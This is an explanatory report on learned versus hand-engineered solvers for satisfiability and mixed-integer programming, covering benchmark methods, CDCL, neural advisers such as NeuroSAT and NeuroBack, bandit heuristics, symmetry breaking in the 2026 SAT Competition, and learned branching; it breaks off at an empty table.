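# Domains where general learning methods arrived without overtaking hand-engineered systems

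## Engineered solvers, learning methods and the meaning of overtaking

A solver is a program that takes a formally stated problem and finds a solution, proves that none exists, or proves that no better one exists. Companies use solvers to plan transport, schedule work and manage energy supply, and engineers use them to check circuits and software for errors. People designed the algorithms and decision rules in most solvers over several decades, so these are hand-engineered systems even where another program has tuned some of the settings.

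A general learning method, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error, and researchers use the same method across many fields. Such methods displaced hand-engineered systems within a few years in image recognition, the board game Go and protein structure prediction. They have not done so in five other fields, where their gains have so far been modest, partial or disputed. The first is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some setting of its variables makes a logical formula true. The second is mixed-integer programming (MIP), which means finding the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The other three are classical planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal; compiler optimization, which makes translated programs faster or smaller; and chip placement,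 which means positioning the components of a chip.

### Hard in the worst case, often easy in practice

Suppose a workshop has two identical machines and five jobs, two that take three hours each and three that take two hours each. Any job can go on either machine, each machine does one job at a time, and the goal is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The problem with specific numbers filled in is called an instance, and different numbers make a different instance.

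A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search without guaranteeing the best choice. A sensible one for scheduling is to give the longest remaining job to the machine that comes free first. With two machines, two three-hour jobs and three two-hour jobs, this rule puts one long job and one short job on each machine, and the last short job then runs until hour seven. Putting both long jobs on one machine and all three short jobs on the other finishes the work at hour six, which is the earliest possible time for twelve hours of work on two machines.

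Five jobs can be assigned to machines in only 32 ways, and a computer can try them all. A hundred jobs can be assigned in $2^{100}$ ways, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Faster methods exist, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every instance in time polynomial in its size would give similarly fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists. In the 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that SAT is hard in this sense, the first such proof for any problem (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023, *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*).

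The proof concerns the worst case, though, which the workshop may never face. If each of the hundred jobs lasts a whole number of hours, ten at most, one machine's total must be a whole number between 0 and 1,000. A program can go through the jobs one by one, keep a list of the totals possible so far, and find the best split in roughly 100,000 steps, which takes a fraction of a second.

Real instances tend to have structure too, though it is usually less visible. Bengio, Lodi and Prouvost (2018), in *Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, write that solvers for NP-hard problems can in practice handle instances with up to millions of variables and constraints. For SAT, Fichte and colleagues describe the standard view that industrial formulas contain a "hidden structure" which solvers exploit implicitly. The same solvers still do badly on certain random and cryptographic formulas,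 and nobody can yet fully characterize which formulas will be hard for them.

Much of the solvers' speed also comes from human work. Fichte and two co-authors compared 20-year-old SAT solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had contributed more than better hardware. For MIP, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speedup since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, including hardware gains, and attributes it to many small improvements across every part of the solver. A learning method therefore competes with all these improvements combined, and copying or beating any one of them gains only a little.

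### Exact and approximate solvers

An exact solver proves that its answer is optimal. For the workshop, it gives a schedule that finishes at hour six and a proof that no schedule can finish sooner. An approximate solver, such as the longest-first rule on its own, returns a schedule without a proof. That is often good enough, and sometimes there isn't time to compute a proof.

When a SAT solver reports that some setting of the variables makes a formula true, anyone can plug in the values and check. To show that no setting does, the solver has to supply a proof, which can be enormous. One proof about Pythagorean triples ran to more than 200 terabytes. The SAT Competition, the annual contest that ranks these programs, requires such proofs in its main track and passes them to formally verified checking programs under its *Output Format* rules.

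MIP solvers mostly rely on branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into smaller ones and discards those that cannot contain a better solution. In the workshop, the solver might put one long job on the first machine and then consider whether to put the other long job on the same machine or the second one. It reaches the same proven answer whichever option it explores first, but the order affects how long the search takes. If it starts with schedules that keep the long jobs together, it soon finds the six-hour schedule, which matches the six-hour bound, and the search ends. If it starts with schedules that separate them, it spends time on options that all take at least seven hours, however the short jobs are shared out.

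Machine learning could be used to make choices like this one. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best exact algorithms still rely on hand-made heuristics for them, because finding the right choice would take too much computation or because the theory does not define one. A bad guess about where to look first slows the search but cannot make the final answer wrong.

### The learning methods

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that pair an input with the right output, so that it does well on new inputs. Imitation learning applies this to decisions, using examples of what an expert did. Inside a solver, the "expert" is often a slow, accurate procedure that a faster model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, which needs no expert, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it.

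A graph neural network is a neural network that processes a graph by passing information between connected nodes. It suits solvers because a MIP instance is easy to represent as a graph that links each variable to the constraints it appears in. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Because its training text includes source code, it can write and edit programs.

What a model learns depends on the instances in its training sample. Bengio and colleagues imagine a delivery company in Montreal, with most of its customers downtown, a few up on Mont Royal, and streets laid out on a grid. The company only needs to solve its own routing problems, and a model trained on its past routes could specialize in them. But the model may fail on instances too different from its training sample. Hand-engineered algorithms also work better on some kinds of instance than others, so learned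 and engineered methods differ in degree here.

### Four roles for learning

The most ambitious use of learning is to replace the solver. For the workshop, a neural network would take in the five job lengths and assign each job to a machine, after training on thousands of solved instances or on the finishing times of its own attempts. It would produce a schedule almost instantly, but without proof that the schedule was the shortest possible. If it produced the seven-hour schedule, its output would not show that six hours was possible. Researchers have tried this mostly on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. Bengio and colleagues conceded that dedicated algorithms performed "orders of magnitude better" than one learned method for building routes.

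Learning can instead guide the solver's decisions while it runs. Branch and bound stays in place, but whenever the search must choose where to split or which part to explore first, a model ranks the options. In the workshop example, a good model would give the top rank to the branch that keeps the two long jobs together. The solver calls the model many times during a single search, so the model has to be fast as well as accurate, and its running time counts against the time it saves.

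A third role is to choose the solver's settings before the search begins. These settings control, for example, how much effort goes into simplifying the instance first. A model could choose them based on how many jobs are in the workshop's order book and how much the jobs vary in length. Algorithm configuration, the automatic choice of settings for a set of instances, is an established practice in SAT, and so is predicting which of several solvers will do best on a given formula. A solver tuned this way still counts as hand-engineered, since people wrote everything that the settings control.

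The newest role for learning is to rewrite the solver's source code. A language model edits the program, a test harness runs each version on sample instances, and the next round of edits starts from the best version. Given the workshop's whole-number jobs, a language model might replace the search with the list of reachable totals. The resulting solver is ordinary code with no neural network inside. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) applies the idea to selected heuristics within a SAT solver, and *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) applies it to a solver's entire code repository. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent write solvers from scratch for each of 189 families of SAT formulas, at an average cost of 37 dollars per solver. They could check the solvers'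 answers, so they did not have to trust the code.

### Three tests of overtaking

A learning method has overtaken a hand-engineered system when it beats a properly tuned version of the best current system on varied instances with comparable resources, and people adopt it as the default. Many published results meet only some of these conditions.

The best current solver can change from year to year. Green and colleagues list a different overall winner of the SAT Competition for each year from 2023 to 2026. Tuning matters as much, since changing a solver's settings can transform its speed, and beating a solver on its default settings may only show that those settings suited the instances badly. In MIP, outsiders have trouble comparing a new solver with the best current ones. The best-known public comparison no longer includes three leading commercial solvers, so a new solver could rank first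 there without being tested against any of them. Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* reports that IBM and FICO demanded the removal of their results for CPLEX and Xpress after a dispute in 2018, and that Gurobi withdrew in August 2024.

Variety matters because no solver is best everywhere. When Green and colleagues ran the four recent winners on their 189 families, each was the best choice for between 17 and 32 percent of them, so winning on one family is weak evidence about the rest. Resources matter too, because a solver with more hardware can solve more formulas. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob, gives 276 formulas solved for the winner of the 2026 competition's main track, which runs solvers sequentially for up to 5,000 seconds per formula. Mallob solved 301 with 800 processor cores and only 200 seconds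 per formula, which is up to 32 times as much processor time. Comparisons should also count the use of graphics processors and the resources spent on training.

Adoption is the slowest test and probably the hardest to fake. SAT has one clear example of a method that passed it, a hand-engineered search method called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The "learning" in CDCL is logical deduction, not machine learning. Only 4 of the 19 solvers in the 2002 competition used CDCL, but almost all modern solvers rely on it.

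Solvers that language models have written or rewritten are hard to classify under these tests, because the solvers themselves are conventional code. Under the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* rules for 2026, AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers compete in separate sub-tracks and cannot win the regular prizes. The list of regular prizewinners therefore does not show whether an AI-written solver was faster.

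### Measuring "better"

SAT researchers usually compare solvers by PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit. Take three instances and a limit of 5,000 seconds. A solver that finishes the first in 100 seconds and the second in 900, and fails on the third, scores

$$\frac{100 + 900 + 2 \times 5{,}000}{3} \approx 3{,}667 \text{ seconds.}$$

Lower scores are better. The one failure accounts for 10,000 of the 11,000 seconds in the sum. Had the solver finished the third instance at 4,999 seconds, its score would have dropped to about 2,000, so finishing just before the limit instead of just after it can matter more than large savings elsewhere. But a solver that solves more instances can still lose, because one that took 4,000 seconds on each of the three would score 4,000, which is worse than the score of the solver that failed on one.

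Margins at the top of the SAT Competition are small. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main-track winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 formulas with a PAR-2 score of 2,265, while the runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 321 with a score of 2,423. The six extra formulas account for up to 150 points of the 158-point lead.

For optimization problems there is a second thing to measure, namely how close a solver has come to a proven optimum when it stops. The optimality gap compares the best solution so far, $z_P$, with the best value that the solver has not yet ruled out, $z_D$. Gurobi's *MIPGap* documentation defines it as

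$$\text{gap} = \frac{|z_P - z_D|}{|z_P|}$$

and by default the solver stops once the gap falls below 0.0001, or 0.01 percent. With the seven-hour schedule in hand and a bound of six hours, the workshop's gap is 1/7, about 14 percent. Finding the six-hour schedule brings it to zero. A large gap does not always mean a poor solution, however. Three two-hour jobs on two machines take four hours at best, yet dividing the total work by two gives a bound of only three, so the gap stays at 25 percent until the solver proves a stronger bound. Nor are gaps from different programs strictly comparable. A reply in *Weird result in GAP with negative best objective values*, a thread on Gurobi's support forum, points out that the modelling system GAMS and the solver SCIP each divide by a different quantity. A neural network that only outputs solutions has no bound of its own, and some exact method has to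 supply one before anyone can compute a gap.

Running times on MIP instances range from under a second to hours, and a plain average mostly reflects the slowest few. The usual remedy is the shifted geometric mean. For running times $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and a shift $s$, typically 10 seconds, it is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} (c_i + s)\right)^{1/N} - s.$$

The geometric mean measures proportional savings, so halving a one-hour run counts as much as halving a one-minute run. The shift keeps trivial instances from dominating the result. For times of 1, 100 and 1,000 seconds, the unshifted geometric mean is 46 seconds. Cutting the first time to 0.1 seconds, a negligible saving, lowers the unshifted mean to 22 seconds but the shifted mean only from 97 to 94.

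Even a careful formula can give unreliable rankings on a narrow set of instances. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann 2019, slides updated March 2026) describes a test on 240 standard MIP instances with their rows and columns shuffled, which leaves the problems mathematically unchanged. OptVerse, which Mittelmann labels "the AI code", came first with a shifted geometric mean of 117 seconds, ahead of the commercial solver COPT at 133. When he reshuffled the instances with a new random seed, COPT came out at 101 seconds and OptVerse at 173. COPT's figure changed by about a quarter between the two runs, so chance or a software update may account for some of the reversal. Still, a 12 percent lead on one shuffling of one benchmark was too small to rely on.

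## Learning inside satisfiability solvers

A SAT solver takes its formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is a list of literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. A machine-learning method can replace the CDCL search that most solvers use, guide it, or adjust it from within.

### How CDCL searches

Installing software is an everyday SAT problem. Suppose there are five packages, $a$ to $e$, and four rules. Packages $a$ and $c$ together require $d$. Package $d$ requires $e$. Packages $a$, $d$ and $e$ cannot all coexist. The user needs $b$ or $c$. With ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the formula is

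$$(\neg a \vee \neg c \vee d) \wedge (\neg d \vee e) \wedge (\neg a \vee \neg d \vee \neg e) \wedge (b \vee c).$$

The solver begins with a decision, which is a guess at the value of one variable. Say it sets $a$ to true. No clause forces another value yet, so it sets $b$ and then $c$ to true. Now the first clause has only one literal left that could satisfy it, so $d$ must be true. This step is called propagation, and solvers spend most of their time on it. The second clause then forces $e$ to be true, which creates a conflict because every literal in the third clause is now false.

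CDCL works out what caused the failure before it undoes any guesses, whereas a simpler search would just undo the last guess and continue. The third clause failed because $a$, $d$ and $e$ were all true, and $e$ was true only because $d$ was. So $a$ and $d$ can never both be true, and the solver adds the clause $(\neg a \vee \neg d)$ to the formula. It then jumps back to the earliest point at which the new clause forces a value, just after the guess about $a$, and drops the guesses about $b$ and $c$. The new clause makes $d$ false, the first clause then makes $c$ false, and the last original clause makes $b$ true. Every rule now holds, whether or not the user installs $e$.

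Here the jump skipped one irrelevant guess, about $b$. On an industrial formula, a jump can skip hundreds. The learned clause also rules out $a$ and $d$ together in every other part of the search. If a conflict arises when there are no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution.

Every so often the solver restarts. It drops all its guesses but keeps the learned clauses and its statistics, so the next attempt usually begins with different variables.

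### Scores, deletion, simplification and proofs

Most of the engineering goes into the choices that this outline leaves open. Solvers since Chaff (2001) have kept an activity score for each variable, and they guess a value next for the variable with the highest score. Every conflict raises the scores of the variables involved, and older contributions fade. In the package example, the scores of $a$, $d$ and $e$ would rise, but not those of $b$ and $c$. The update takes a few additions per conflict. Many solvers also store the last value each variable had and try it first the next time.

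Learned clauses accumulate, and each one slows propagation, so the solver has to delete most of them. Glucose, a solver that won competitions in 2011 and 2012, rates a clause by how many separate decisions its variables depend on. It deletes the clauses with the highest counts first, because a clause that connects two decisions is likely to force a variable's value again soon, while one that connects thirty probably isn't.

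Simplification can shrink a formula before the search begins. To eliminate a variable, the solver combines each clause containing it with each clause containing its negation, then deletes the originals. Eliminating $e$ from the package formula replaces the second and third clauses with the single clause $(\neg a \vee \neg d)$, which the search otherwise had to learn from a conflict. Solvers eliminate a variable only when this does not increase the number of clauses. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, call variable elimination the most effective preprocessing available. Since about 2009, winning solvers have also paused during the search to simplify again.

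The learned clauses also serve as a proof. To check $(\neg a \vee \neg d)$, a separate program sets $a$ and $d$ to true, propagates, and reaches a conflict, which confirms that the clause follows from the formula. A full proof of unsatisfiability is a list of such clauses ending in a contradiction. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* that their solver Kissat writes compact proofs that are slow to check, while the related solver CaDiCaL adds hints that make checking much faster. In the 2025 competition, Codel and colleagues allowed the checkers 45,000 seconds per formula, nine times the solver's limit, and counted the formula as unsolved if a checker ran out of time.

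A network that only predicts "no solution" produces no proof to check, whereas a CDCL solver given poor guidance still produces one, though it is longer.

### Thirty years of solvers on the same computers

To measure how much the engineering has achieved, Biere and colleagues collected solvers that had won past competitions and ran them on identical machines. Some of the old programs silently cut off long clauses or failed on 64-bit systems, and fixing them took nearly 10,000 lines of patches. The table shows some of the results, with 400 formulas in each set and a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula.

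| Solver | A notable feature | Solved, 2022 formulas | Solved, 2023 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1997) | clause learning | 7 | 15 |
| Chaff (2001) | activity scores | 47 | 87 |
| MiniSat (2008) | shorter learned clauses | 190 | 141 |
| Glucose (2011) | clause ratings | 191 | 165 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | bandit-based scores | 237 | 181 |
| Kissat (2020) | better choice of values to try | 276 | 220 |
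| Kissat-MAB (2021) | bandit choice between scores | 284 | 223 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | added variables that shorten formulas | 272 | 285 |
| New Kissat (2024) | further simplification | 301 | 290 |

The experiment was a reply to a claim that there had been "no major performance breakthrough" in close to two decades. Biere and colleagues attribute the claim to Karem Sakallah and to João Marques-Silva, one of the creators of GRASP. The 2006 version of MiniSat solved 147 of the formulas from 2022, about half as many as Kissat-MAB, which makes it hard to argue that solvers stopped improving.

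Some evidence still supports the sceptics. Of 324 formulas from the 2004 competition, Glucose had already solved 246 by 2011, and Kissat solved only 264 in 2020. Few solvable formulas may have remained in that set, but the recent gains do look larger on recent formulas. Biere and colleagues also acknowledge that they have a stake in the result, as competition organizers and entrants, and that developers train their solvers on past competition formulas. No method has displaced CDCL, and whether thirty years of improvements to it amount to a breakthrough depends partly on the definition of the word.

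SBVA-CaDiCaL's results show how much the choice of formulas affects a comparison between solvers. The solver introduces new variables to shorten formulas. If each of three variables appears in a clause with each of three others, the formula needs nine clauses, and one extra variable cuts that to six. SBVA-CaDiCaL beat the previous year's winner by 53 formulas on the 2023 set and lost to it by nine on the 2022 set. Teams submit their own formulas to the competition, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams in 2023 submitted ones that suited their techniques.

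### Networks that predict and networks that advise

The best-known attempt to do without CDCL is NeuroSAT, which Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) described in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. It is a graph neural network with a node for each literal and each clause. The nodes exchange messages for several rounds, then the literals vote on whether the formula has a solution. The only training label for each formula was one bit indicating whether it had a solution. The researchers generated the training formulas in random pairs that differed in a single literal, one with a solution and one without, so that the network couldn't rely on crude statistics such as the number of clauses.

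On formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT's predictions were right 85 percent of the time. The researchers could also read a solution from the network's internal state for 70 percent of the satisfiable formulas, although they had never trained it to produce solutions. A CDCL solver, however, handles formulas of this size almost instantly and with certainty. Selsam and colleagues said that NeuroSAT was not competitive with the best solvers.

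Selsam and Bjørner (2019) then put a simplified version of the network inside existing solvers, in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*. Their system, NeuroCore, predicts which variables belong to an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that is contradictory on its own. The solver periodically overwrites its activity scores with these predictions, then continues as usual. With NeuroCore, MiniSat solved 10 percent more formulas from the 2018 competition within 5,000 seconds than it did alone, and Glucose solved 11 percent more.

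MiniSat and Glucose were well-known solvers but no longer the best. When Biere and colleagues ran solvers on the 2022 formulas, the 2018 competition winner solved 25 percent more than the 2008 MiniSat and 14 percent more than the 2016 Glucose. NeuroCore's gains were measured on different formulas, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that those gains would not have made either solver as good as the 2018 winner.

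*NeuroBack* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had a stronger baseline, the leading solver Kissat. The researchers trained a graph network on about 120,000 formulas to predict the backbone, meaning the variables that take the same value in every solution. The network runs once, before the search, and Kissat tries the predicted values first. This helped Kissat solve up to 5.2 percent more formulas from the 2022 competition and 7.4 percent more from 2023. But engineers were making gains of similar size without a network. Between its 2020 and 2024 versions, Kissat improved by 9 percent on the 2022 formulas and by 32 percent on the 2023 ones.

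Both advisers learn to predict something that experts believe is useful, such as a core or a backbone. In *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, Tönshoff and Grohe (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train a graph network to reduce the solver's computation, so nobody has to decide in advance what good advice looks like. The network processes the formula once and gives each variable a weight and a preferred value, which the solver combines with its own scores. The method more than doubled the solver's speed in some cases, and it carried over to larger formulas than those in training. However, the test formulas came from particular families, such as random formulas and graph colouring, and the base solvers, Glucose and March, are both older than Kissat. A twofold speedup on one family is useful to someone who solves that family every day, but it is weak evidence of how the method would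 perform on a mixed competition set.

This line of work has had little visible effect on the people who build solvers. *LIPIcs, Volume 377* (Ignatiev and Szeider, 2026) collects the papers of the field's main conference, and none of the 41 abstracts describes a neural network guiding a SAT solver. The solver papers are about new forms of deduction, simplification and proof checking. Machine-learning researchers tend to publish elsewhere, so the absence mostly reflects what solver developers are working on.

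### Why a solver can seldom consult a network

Suppose a solver makes 10,000 decisions a second, spending a tenth of a millisecond on each decision and the propagation that follows, and a graph network takes 50 milliseconds to process the formula. Running the network before every decision would slow the solver to about 20 decisions a second. To finish as quickly as it would without the network, the solver would have to make roughly 500 times fewer decisions.

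These figures are only illustrative. Large formulas make the problem worse, because the network has to pass messages along every connection between a variable and a clause, and there may be millions of them. Activity scores need only a few additions. Kurin and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem with Graph-Q-SAT, a network that uses reinforcement learning to choose which variable to guess. It cut the number of search steps on random formulas by a factor of two to three, but they wrote that reducing the running time of modern solvers would take more work.

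NeuroBack runs its network only once, so the time this takes hardly matters. Even ten seconds is 0.2 percent of a 5,000-second run. But the network's predictions then have to stay useful while the solver learns many new clauses and updates its activity scores after every conflict. NeuroCore's occasional updates are a compromise between running the network once and running it constantly. Integer programming solvers make fewer decisions and spend longer on each, which leaves more time to run a network.

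### The learning that solvers adopted

The learning used in winning solvers is much simpler. It treats some choice in the search as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide the plays between the one that has paid best so far and others that might be better.

Liang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Rate Based Branching Heuristic for SAT Solvers*, made each variable a slot machine. Its payout is the share of new learned clauses that it helped to produce while it had a value. If the solver learned $L$ clauses in that period and the variable took part in $P$ of them, the reward is $r = P/L$, and the solver updates the variable's score $Q$ by

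$$Q \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q + \alpha\, r.$$

If a variable with a score of 0.05 took part in 5 of the last 20 clauses and $\alpha$ is 0.1, its reward is 0.25 and its new score is 0.07. The solver guesses a value for the variable with the highest score. This rule first appeared in MapleSAT, whose descendants, the Maple solvers, won the main track every year from 2016 to 2019.

Kissat-MAB, the 2021 winner, applies the idea one level up. Cherif, Habet and Terrioux (2021), in *Combining VSIDS and CHB Using Restarts in SAT*, had two existing ways to score variables and no reason to expect either to be best on every formula. At each restart, their bandit picks the scoring rule $i$ with the highest value of

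$$\bar{r}_i + \sqrt{\frac{c \ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the rule's average reward so far, $n_i$ is how often the solver has used it, $t$ is the number of restarts and $c$ is a constant. The second term grows for a neglected rule, so the solver tries it again from time to time. The reward favours a rule that keeps the search on a small set of variables.

The gain was small. Biere and colleagues reported that Kissat-MAB solved 3,953 of the 5,355 formulas in the competition's anniversary set, 1.7 percent more than the 3,886 solved by the 2020 Kissat, and the bandit may not account for the whole difference. But the bandit takes almost no computation and needs no graphics processor. It also starts afresh on every formula instead of relying on a training set, so it avoids the failures that occur when a formula is unlike the training data. A neural adviser has to perform considerably better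 than the bandit to justify the extra machinery.

A third kind of light learning is choosing a whole solver for each formula. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2008) computes simple features of the formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables. It then uses a separate regression model for each solver to predict running time from these features, and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. SATzilla also did well in competition, winning three gold medals in 2007.

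Selection works because solvers have different strengths. In runs by Biere and colleagues on the 2022 formulas, a 2011 version of March, which doesn't use CDCL, solved only 44 but was the fastest of all the solvers on 17. SATzilla's approach has since disappeared from the main track because of the SAT Competition's rules, not its speed. To encourage new solving methods, the 2026 rules exclude "pure portfolios" that combine solvers from different groups.

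### Symmetry breaking and the 2026 competition

The main-track winner in 2026 owed its success to an old idea from outside machine learning. In the earlier workshop example, no schedule on the two identical machines finishes all five jobs by hour five. A solver that proves this with the first job on machine one may then have to repeat the proof with the machines swapped. Adding a clause that puts the first job on machine one avoids the duplicate work. Ten identical machines can be relabeled in more than 3.6 million ways, and the savings can be very large.

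Symmetry-breaking tools look for such relabellings automatically and add clauses that exclude the duplicates. *Satsuma* (Anders, Brenner and Rattan, 2026) presents a tool that does this before the search, so the solver needs no changes, and reports that it speeds up Kissat on competition formulas. The usual method puts the symmetric solutions in dictionary order and adds constraints that keep only the first. These constraints can be long, and they may enlarge the formula enough to cancel the speedup.

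*Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) describes a tool that breaks symmetries by adding only clauses with one or two literals. These short clauses let the tool simplify the rest of the formula, which may expose hidden symmetries. The tool looks for these, breaks any it finds and simplifies again. With CaDiCaL as the solver, this improved the PAR-2 score by 22 percent on the 2025 competition formulas and by 12 percent on the larger anniversary set.

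Proofs were the main obstacle. The clause that puts the first job on machine one excludes some valid schedules, so it does not follow from the formula, and the ordinary check by propagation rejects it. The proof must instead show that if the formula has a solution, it has one that satisfies the extra clause. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders with Auxiliary Variables*, sped up the writing and checking of these proofs by orders of magnitude.

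Kissat was already a strong base for other solvers. It won all three main-track categories in 2024, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*. Its developers entered essentially the same version in 2025, and it still came second, behind AE-Kissat-MAB. An entry combining Satsuma with Kissat finished outside the top three that year. In 2026, satsuma-iter+kissat, whose name suggests that it uses the repeated version of symmetry breaking, solved 276 formulas and won the main track.

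Satsuma helped in the parallel track too. According to SAtRes, Mallob with Satsuma added solved 300 formulas within 1,000 seconds each on 32 cores, while the runner-up solved 282. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mallob runs Satsuma before Kissat's simplifications because variable elimination can destroy the symmetries Satsuma needs. Despite the two wins, symmetry breaking may help less on other formulas. Each main-track team had to submit 20 new formulas, and the smaller gain on the anniversary set suggests that recent competition formulas suit the method unusually well.

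People probably designed the winning main-track solver, since the competition has separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. Schreiber and colleagues, whose team includes two of Satsuma's developers, state that the code for their Mallob entry "has not been AI-tuned" and has no lines from AIs acting autonomously. Their statement does not cover satsuma-iter+kissat, and it leaves open whether a programmer used an AI assistant while writing the Mallob code.

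## Learning which variable to branch on in integer programming

Running a neural network at each decision slows an integer programming solver less than a SAT solver, because the integer programming solver already has to solve an optimization problem between decisions. Machine-learning researchers have concentrated on choosing which variable to split a problem on.

### Branch and bound with two variables

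Suppose a workshop makes $x$ tables and $y$ chairs a week. A table earns 5 units of profit and takes 10 hours. A chair earns 4 units and takes 6 hours. The workshop has 45 hours and room to store five pieces of furniture, so the problem is

$$\max\; 5x + 4y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 5, \quad 10x + 6y \le 45, \quad x, y \in \{0, 1, 2, \dots\}.$$

The solver starts with the linear relaxation, which is the same problem without the whole-number requirement and is quick to solve. Its best solution is 3.75 tables and 1.25 chairs, for a profit of 23.75. The workshop can't build that, but 23.75 is an upper bound on the profit of any whole-number plan.

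Next, the solver branches on a variable with a fractional value, here $x$, creating one subproblem with $x \le 3$ and another with $x \ge 4$. Every whole-number plan falls into one of the two. The relaxation of the first gives 3 tables and 2 chairs, a usable plan with a profit of 23. The relaxation of the second gives 4 tables and 0.83 chairs, with a profit of 23.33. The second subproblem might still contain a whole-number plan that earns more than 23, so the solver splits it on $y$. With $y \le 0$, the relaxation gives a profit of only 22.5, so the solver discards that subproblem. With $y \ge 1$, no plan is possible, because four tables and a chair take 46 hours. The plan that earns 23 is therefore optimal.

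This search had five nodes, the original problem and its four subproblems. Splitting on $y$ first would have taken seven. A real solver would stop sooner in both cases, because it would detect that profits here are always whole numbers. The difference hardly matters on a problem this small, but it does on large ones. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, 2026) cites experiments in which naive branching rules made a solver more than eight times slower.

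### Strong branching and its cheaper substitutes

Strong branching tries out each split before choosing one. For every variable with a fractional value, the solver creates both subproblems, solves their relaxations and records how far the bound moves in each. If the bound improves by $\Delta^-$ in the lower subproblem and by $\Delta^+$ in the upper one, the usual score is

$$\max(\Delta^-, \eta) \times \max(\Delta^+, \eta),$$

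where $\eta$ is a tiny constant, such as $10^{-6}$, that stops a zero on one side from cancelling the other. In the furniture example, splitting on $x$ lowers the bound from 23.75 to 23 and 23.33, so its score is $0.75 \times 0.42 \approx 0.31$. Splitting on $y$ lowers it to 23.5 and 23, for a score of $0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.19$. Strong branching picks $x$, which leads to the smaller tree. The score is a product because the solver has to finish both subproblems, and a split that makes great progress on one side and none on the other leaves it with a subproblem as hard as the original.

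The trees are usually small, but the solver must solve two extra linear programs per candidate. With 200 fractional variables, it would solve 400 linear programs before making a single split.

Pseudocosts are estimates based on past splits, and they take less computation. When the solver split on $x$ at 3.75, moving down by 0.75 reduced profit by 0.75, or 1 per unit of $x$, and moving up by 0.25 reduced it by 0.42, or 1.67 per unit. If $x$ later has the value 2.4 in another subproblem, the solver predicts that profit will fall by $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$ if $x$ moves down and by $0.6 \times 1.67 = 1$ if it moves up, without solving either new subproblem. It averages these rates over all the splits it has made on the variable. Pseudocosts are weak at the start of the search, when the choices matter most, because there are no past splits to average.

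Reliability branching applies strong branching to a variable until the solver has branched on it often enough for its pseudocosts to be reliable, then uses the pseudocosts. The open-source solver SCIP uses a version of this rule by default, which also includes some other statistics. Scavuzzo, Aardal and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning augmented branch and bound for mixed integer linear programming*, point out that solvers have long collected data during the search to inform their decisions. With machine learning, an algorithm rather than an expert works out how to turn the data into a decision. A learned rule therefore has to outperform an engineered rule that already adapts to each problem during the search.

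### Imitating the expert with a graph neural network

Strong branching suits imitation learning because a researcher needs to run it only once, to collect examples. *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) describes a graph neural network trained to imitate strong branching.

The network's input is the graph of variables and constraints, with numbers describing the current subproblem, such as a variable's value in the relaxation. Information passes from the variables to the constraints and back once, so each variable ends up with a summary of the constraints it appears in and the other variables in those constraints. The network then turns these summaries into a probability for each candidate variable.

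The network was trained to predict the variable that strong branching had chosen. If it gave that variable probability $p$, its loss was $-\log p$, which is about 0.7 when $p$ is one half and close to zero when $p$ is near one. Gasse and colleagues had considered reinforcement learning, but an untrained policy branches badly, which makes searches very long, so early training would have been too slow.

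They trained a separate network for each of four families of randomly generated problems, with 100,000 recorded decisions per family:

- Set covering asks for the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every item.
- Combinatorial auctions ask for the most profitable bids that don't claim the same item twice.
- Capacitated facility location asks which depots to open, and which customers each should serve, when depots have limited capacity.
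- Maximum independent set asks for the largest group of points in a network with no two connected.

On new problems of the training size, the network and strong branching had the same first choice between 57 and 71 percent of the time. The table gives shifted geometric means of solving times in seconds, with SCIP's default rule before the slash and the network after it. All the networks were trained on the smallest size.

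| Family | Training size | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
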